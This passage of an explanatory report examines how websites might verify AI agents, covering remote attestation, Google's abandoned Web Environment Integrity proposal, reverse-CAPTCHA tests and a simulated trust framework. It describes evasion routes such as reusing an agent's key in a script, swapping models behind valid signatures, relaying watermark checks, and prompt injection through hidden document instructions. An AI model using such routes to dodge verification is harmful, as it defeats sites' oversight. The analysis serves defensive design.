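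Limiting each person to one credential also makes mistakes more serious. Someone who loses a VPN account can subscribe to another, but a person whose only credential is stolen or wrongly blocked has no other to use. People without the required documents might never get a credential.

Using government documents doesn't guarantee anonymity either. The European Union's digital identity wallet is meant to let people prove single facts, such as their age. Cloudflare's survey found that the planned proofs contained fixed elements, including signatures, that sites could compare to track a person. The plan relied partly on rules to prevent this. MoLE's drafts include an option that would avoid this problem. A browser would use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a digital document from an accepted issuer, without revealing the document or the issuer.

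## Attestation: proving what software is running

Other software can use an agent's signing key, just as a program can use a personhood credential lent by its holder. Suppose a developer gets a shopping agent's key onto a list of approved agents, then copies the key into a short script that submits the same form all night. The script's signatures would all be valid. The developer could also keep the agent but switch it to a cheaper AI model, and the signatures would look no different. Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Agentness* that websites already have this problem with people, because a program can log in with a person's password.

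A site operator who wants to know what software is visiting therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the key. One source is the visitor's computer, which can report what it is running.

### How remote attestation works

Most modern phones and computers contain protected hardware that their owner can't reconfigure, with a signing key from the manufacturer inside it. Suppose a bank wants to know what software is running on an agent's server:

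1. As the server starts, the protected hardware measures each program before it runs. The measurement is a hash of the whole program, so changing a single character produces a different one.
2. The hardware adds each measurement to a running value: new value = H(old value, measurement), where H is a hash function. A program that loads later can't erase an earlier one from this record.
3. The bank sends a random number. The hardware signs it together with the running value, so the server can't reuse an old answer.
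4. The bank checks the signature and compares the value with the one that the approved software would produce.

The EFF opposes using such reports on the web, but in *WEI?* it calls them highly reliable unless someone has bypassed the hardware's protections.

For an AI agent, the measured files could include the program's code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the agent's configuration, such as its list of tools and its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). The bank could then confirm that the agent uses the same weights that an auditor tested. But the hardware can only measure files on its own computer. An agent on a laptop often relies on a model that runs on a company's servers, and the company would have to attest to those servers separately.

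Attestation also can't show what the agent was told after it started. The user's request and the text of web pages arrive later, so if a malicious page leads the agent to send money to a thief, the measurements stay the same. The measurements also don't predict behaviour, as Otsuka and colleagues stressed.

### Web Environment Integrity

In April 2023, four Google engineers proposed bringing attestation to ordinary web browsing. Wiser, Benko and colleagues (2023), in *Web Environment Integrity Explainer*, wanted sites to be able to detect fake advertising views, fake social media activity and cheating in games without fingerprinting visitors. It would have worked like this:

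1. A web page asks the browser for an attestation and supplies a value tied to that particular request, so that nobody can attach the answer to a different one.
2. The browser passes a hash of this value to an "attester", usually part of the operating system, which signs a token.
3. The page sends the token to the site's server, which checks the signature and decides whether it trusts the attester.

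The token would contain the name of the attester, such as Google Play, and its verdict on whether the device was trustworthy. The engineers ruled out including a unique device ID but hadn't decided whether to include the browser's name.

Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* explains why that decision mattered. If the token covers only the device, an attacker can buy one approved phone and use it to produce tokens for many bots. A limit per device would force the attacker to buy more phones, but it wouldn't stop someone from cheating in a game with a modified browser on a genuine phone. To prevent that, the token has to cover the browser, and the site has to keep a list of browsers it trusts. This would shut out people who build their own browser, and probably Linux users too, because an operating system that its owner can change could interfere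 with the browser.

Wiser and colleagues wrote that a modified browser could still request an attestation. Educated Guesswork replied that a site that relied on such an attestation would give up the security it wanted.

Vivaldi has told most sites since 2019 that it is Chrome, and it could not have kept doing this if tokens named the browser. In *What's happening with Google's new "dangerous" Web-Environment-Integrity specification*, Vivaldi called Google's proposal "toxic to the open Web". The EFF also defended false answers. Privacy tools often send sites plausible but wrong details about a device, because a site might refuse a visitor who sends none. Under Google's proposal, people could have withheld the description of their device but not changed it.

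*Intent to Prototype* (Wiser, 2023) announced plans to build a prototype for Android, and some of the first replies raised the same fear of exclusion. Wiser shared it and suggested a "holdback", in which devices would withhold the attestation in a small share of cases. If that share were 5%, a site that required attestation and had a million attestable visitors a day would turn away 50,000 of them. Client Hints' invented brands rely on the same idea.

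But Wiser acknowledged that a bot could also send no token and hide among the 50,000. Companies that fight fraud had said that holdbacks would make the system less useful to them. The EFF expected many sites to accept the loss of visitors. It also said Google had a conflict of interest in choosing the holdback percentage, because it could charge more for advertising clicks if more of them were authenticated.

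Rick Byers, a Chromium developer, asked what the proposal would mean for someone building a browser from source. Wiser had no firm answer beyond holdbacks. Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, urged Google to retract the proposal. Google announced on 2 November 2023, in *Increasing trust for embedded media*, that the Chrome team was no longer considering the proposal.

### Attestation that remains in use

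Google kept Play Integrity, which lets the maker of an Android app check the app and the device it runs on. It also planned a narrower check for video and audio embedded in Android apps. Apple's App Attest is a similar service for apps. Since 2022, Apple's Private Access Tokens have also let websites rely on device attestation through anonymous tokens. Mozilla says Apple's tokens protect privacy, but objects that a device qualifies only if its manufacturer keeps overall control of it.

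*Attestation News* (Tsai, 2026) collects recent complaints about these systems. GrapheneOS, an independent version of Android, says that banks and government services are the main adopters and that attestation will increasingly lock out competing hardware and operating systems. GrapheneOS has an obvious interest as one of those competitors, but others have made similar criticisms of the European Union's age-verification project since one of its maintainers confirmed that hardware-bound attestation was mandatory.

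Google also returned to checking devices for websites. In April 2026, *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) presented a product meant partly to deal with fraud by AI agents. In one of its tests, the visitor scans a QR code with a phone. According to Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026), Android phones need a recent version of Google Play Services to pass, so those without Google's software fail by default. The EFF's *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible* (Doctorow, 2026) likened the test to the abandoned proposal.

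Google describes the phone test as experimental and offers visual and audio challenges as alternatives. People with other phones can still get in as long as those alternatives remain available. But bots can also solve these challenges, which gives sites a reason to remove them.

### Whether the objections apply to agents

A site could request attestation only from visitors that say they are agents. A bank would then learn more about an honest agent, but an agent posing as Chrome would never get the request. To catch that agent, the site would have to demand attestation from every browser, and all the objections to Web Environment Integrity would apply again.

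Even that might not work, because an AI could operate the screen, keyboard and mouse of a fully attested device, as Byers noted in 2023. Some agents now work in much this way, using screenshots. The device could truthfully attest that it was running an unmodified copy of Chrome while an agent was operating it.

Excluding modified software could do more harm with agents than with browsers, because an agent has more parts that people might want to change. Suppose an open-source agent has 10 versions in use, works with 5 models and has 20 common combinations of tools. A shop that accepted only exact measurements would need 1,000 approved values, and a user who added one line to the system prompt would match none of them. A user who fixed a security hole in their own copy would lose access until somebody approved the fix. Few shops would maintain such a list, and most would probably accept only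 a few large companies' agents, which critics of approval lists already fear.

The argument that people should control their own devices is weaker for hosted agents, because the servers belong to the operator. The EFF accepts attestation in some settings, such as when a voting-machine maker checks its machines in the field. A bank asking Meta to prove which version of Muse is moving a customer's money seems closer to that case than to a newspaper inspecting its readers' browsers. But the argument is as strong for an agent on a laptop as it was for browsers. If banks came to expect proof that mainly hosted agents could provide, they would push people towards agents whose operators can see everything they do.

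### Proof-of-Agentness

Xu and Li propose a test that needs no special hardware and no list of approved versions. Roughly a CAPTCHA in reverse, it lets a site check whether a language model is taking part in the interaction, meaning that the model's output helps to interpret information, choose an action or write a response. The test is meant for services built for agents, where a script can submit junk at almost no cost, while a real agent has to pay for the model's work.

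The site keeps a secret library of report templates. For each test, it fills one with random facts and asks a question about them. Because the site generated the facts, it can work out the answer without a model. In one example, a 624-word laboratory report gives IC50 measurements for two receptors, 0.14 for GABA-A and 8.35 for CXCR4, among dozens of other figures. The visitor has to say which receptor has the higher value.

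Eight models answered 772 of 800 questions correctly (96.5%), with individual scores from 85% to 100%. Two simple scripts scored 21% and 4%. The models' median times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds, and each answer used about 1,650 tokens, the fragments of text that companies bill by. The site took about a third of a millisecond to create a test and check the answer.

A site would still have to limit retries. If each attempt is independent, a script that succeeds 21% of the time has a 91% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.79¹⁰). Requiring three correct answers in a row would reduce the script's chance to 0.9%, but an average model would then pass only 90% of the time. An attacker could also write a better script, especially after seeing enough questions to reconstruct the templates. Xu and Li therefore recommend replacing the library periodically.

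A dishonest operator may find it easier to use a model for the test and a script for everything else. One test spread over 1,000 requests adds less than two tokens per request. Testing more often would increase the operator's token use, but it would do the same for honest agents.

Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents by their behaviour. They recorded 720 visits to a test shop by 12 people, six kinds of scripted bot and three kinds of agent. Some of the bots used agents' tools to pose as agents. Four classifiers, trained on two shopping tasks and tested on a third, averaged 95.8% accuracy, and the best made no mistakes in 600 visits. Two of the others mistook about 13% of bot visits for agent visits. The same bots and agents appeared in both training and testing, and all three agents used the same family of models, so the study doesn't show how well the method would recognise an unfamiliar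 agent.

A site could combine these results into a score from 0 to 100. A visitor would score 100 either by passing the test or by presenting a verified declaration that it is an agent, such as a Web Bot Auth signature. A script with an agent's key would therefore score 100 without using a model.

Passing the test doesn't show which agent is visiting, either, since almost any recent model can pass. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to check which model an agent is using. Before granting the agent a credential, the issuer sends it a new prompt and checks the reply for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the model adds to its text. Later, other agents can give the agent small tasks to check that it and its tools are working. But the issuer checks the watermark only when granting the credential, so the operator could switch models afterwards. An impostor might also pass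 the watermark check by forwarding the prompt to the real model.

### Agent Trust Infrastructure

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) combines identity with attestation for agents that work across organisations. Each organisation issues certificates to its own agents and exchanges public keys with its partners. When a request arrives, software outside the AI model checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the agent's model, tools and system prompt with approved versions. It then checks each attempt to read or change a database, and records the actions it allows in a signed log.

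The researchers simulated eight organisations resembling universities, but the attacks involved only two. They tried 14 attacks on five models, mostly from 2024, with five wordings and three repetitions each. A panel of AI models judged whether each attack had failed. Switching on every blocking check raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%, and the agents completed ordinary tasks about as often as before. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request.

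| Attack | Stopped without the checks | Stopped with all blocking checks |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger with no key asks for a student's record | 20% | 100% |
| Someone replaces the agent's model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces one of its tools | 79% | 100% |
| Someone alters its system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| A document contains hidden instructions | 51% | 52% |

Without the checks, nothing stopped the model replacement because the substitute did the job, as a cheaper model behind a valid key would. As the last two rows show, a hash reveals a change to the system prompt but not a malicious instruction in something the agent reads.

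The perfect scores for attestation are less impressive than they look because the simulation ran as a single program, in which one part compared the names of models and tools, and a hash of the prompt, with stored values. It used no protected hardware to take measurements and included no computer set up to falsify them. The overall figure also includes some results that Nguyen and Husain inferred instead of measuring. Among the 11 attacks they ran at every stage, the share that was stopped rose from 40% to 80%.

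The simulation also didn't check the outside agent that sent a request, which is the check a website would need most. Instead, it checked the first agent to receive the request, inside that agent's own organisation. Nguyen and Husain have released a separate software package in which the receiving organisation does check the sender, but their results don't cover it. The package relies on a report from the sender's own computer, so someone who controls that computer can falsify it.

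In the package, the sender's organisation also decides which model, tools and prompt count as approved. This avoids much of the exclusion that critics of Web Environment Integrity feared, because an organisation can approve its own modified version of an open-source agent. But a dishonest organisation can also approve a malicious prompt, and its agent will pass the check.
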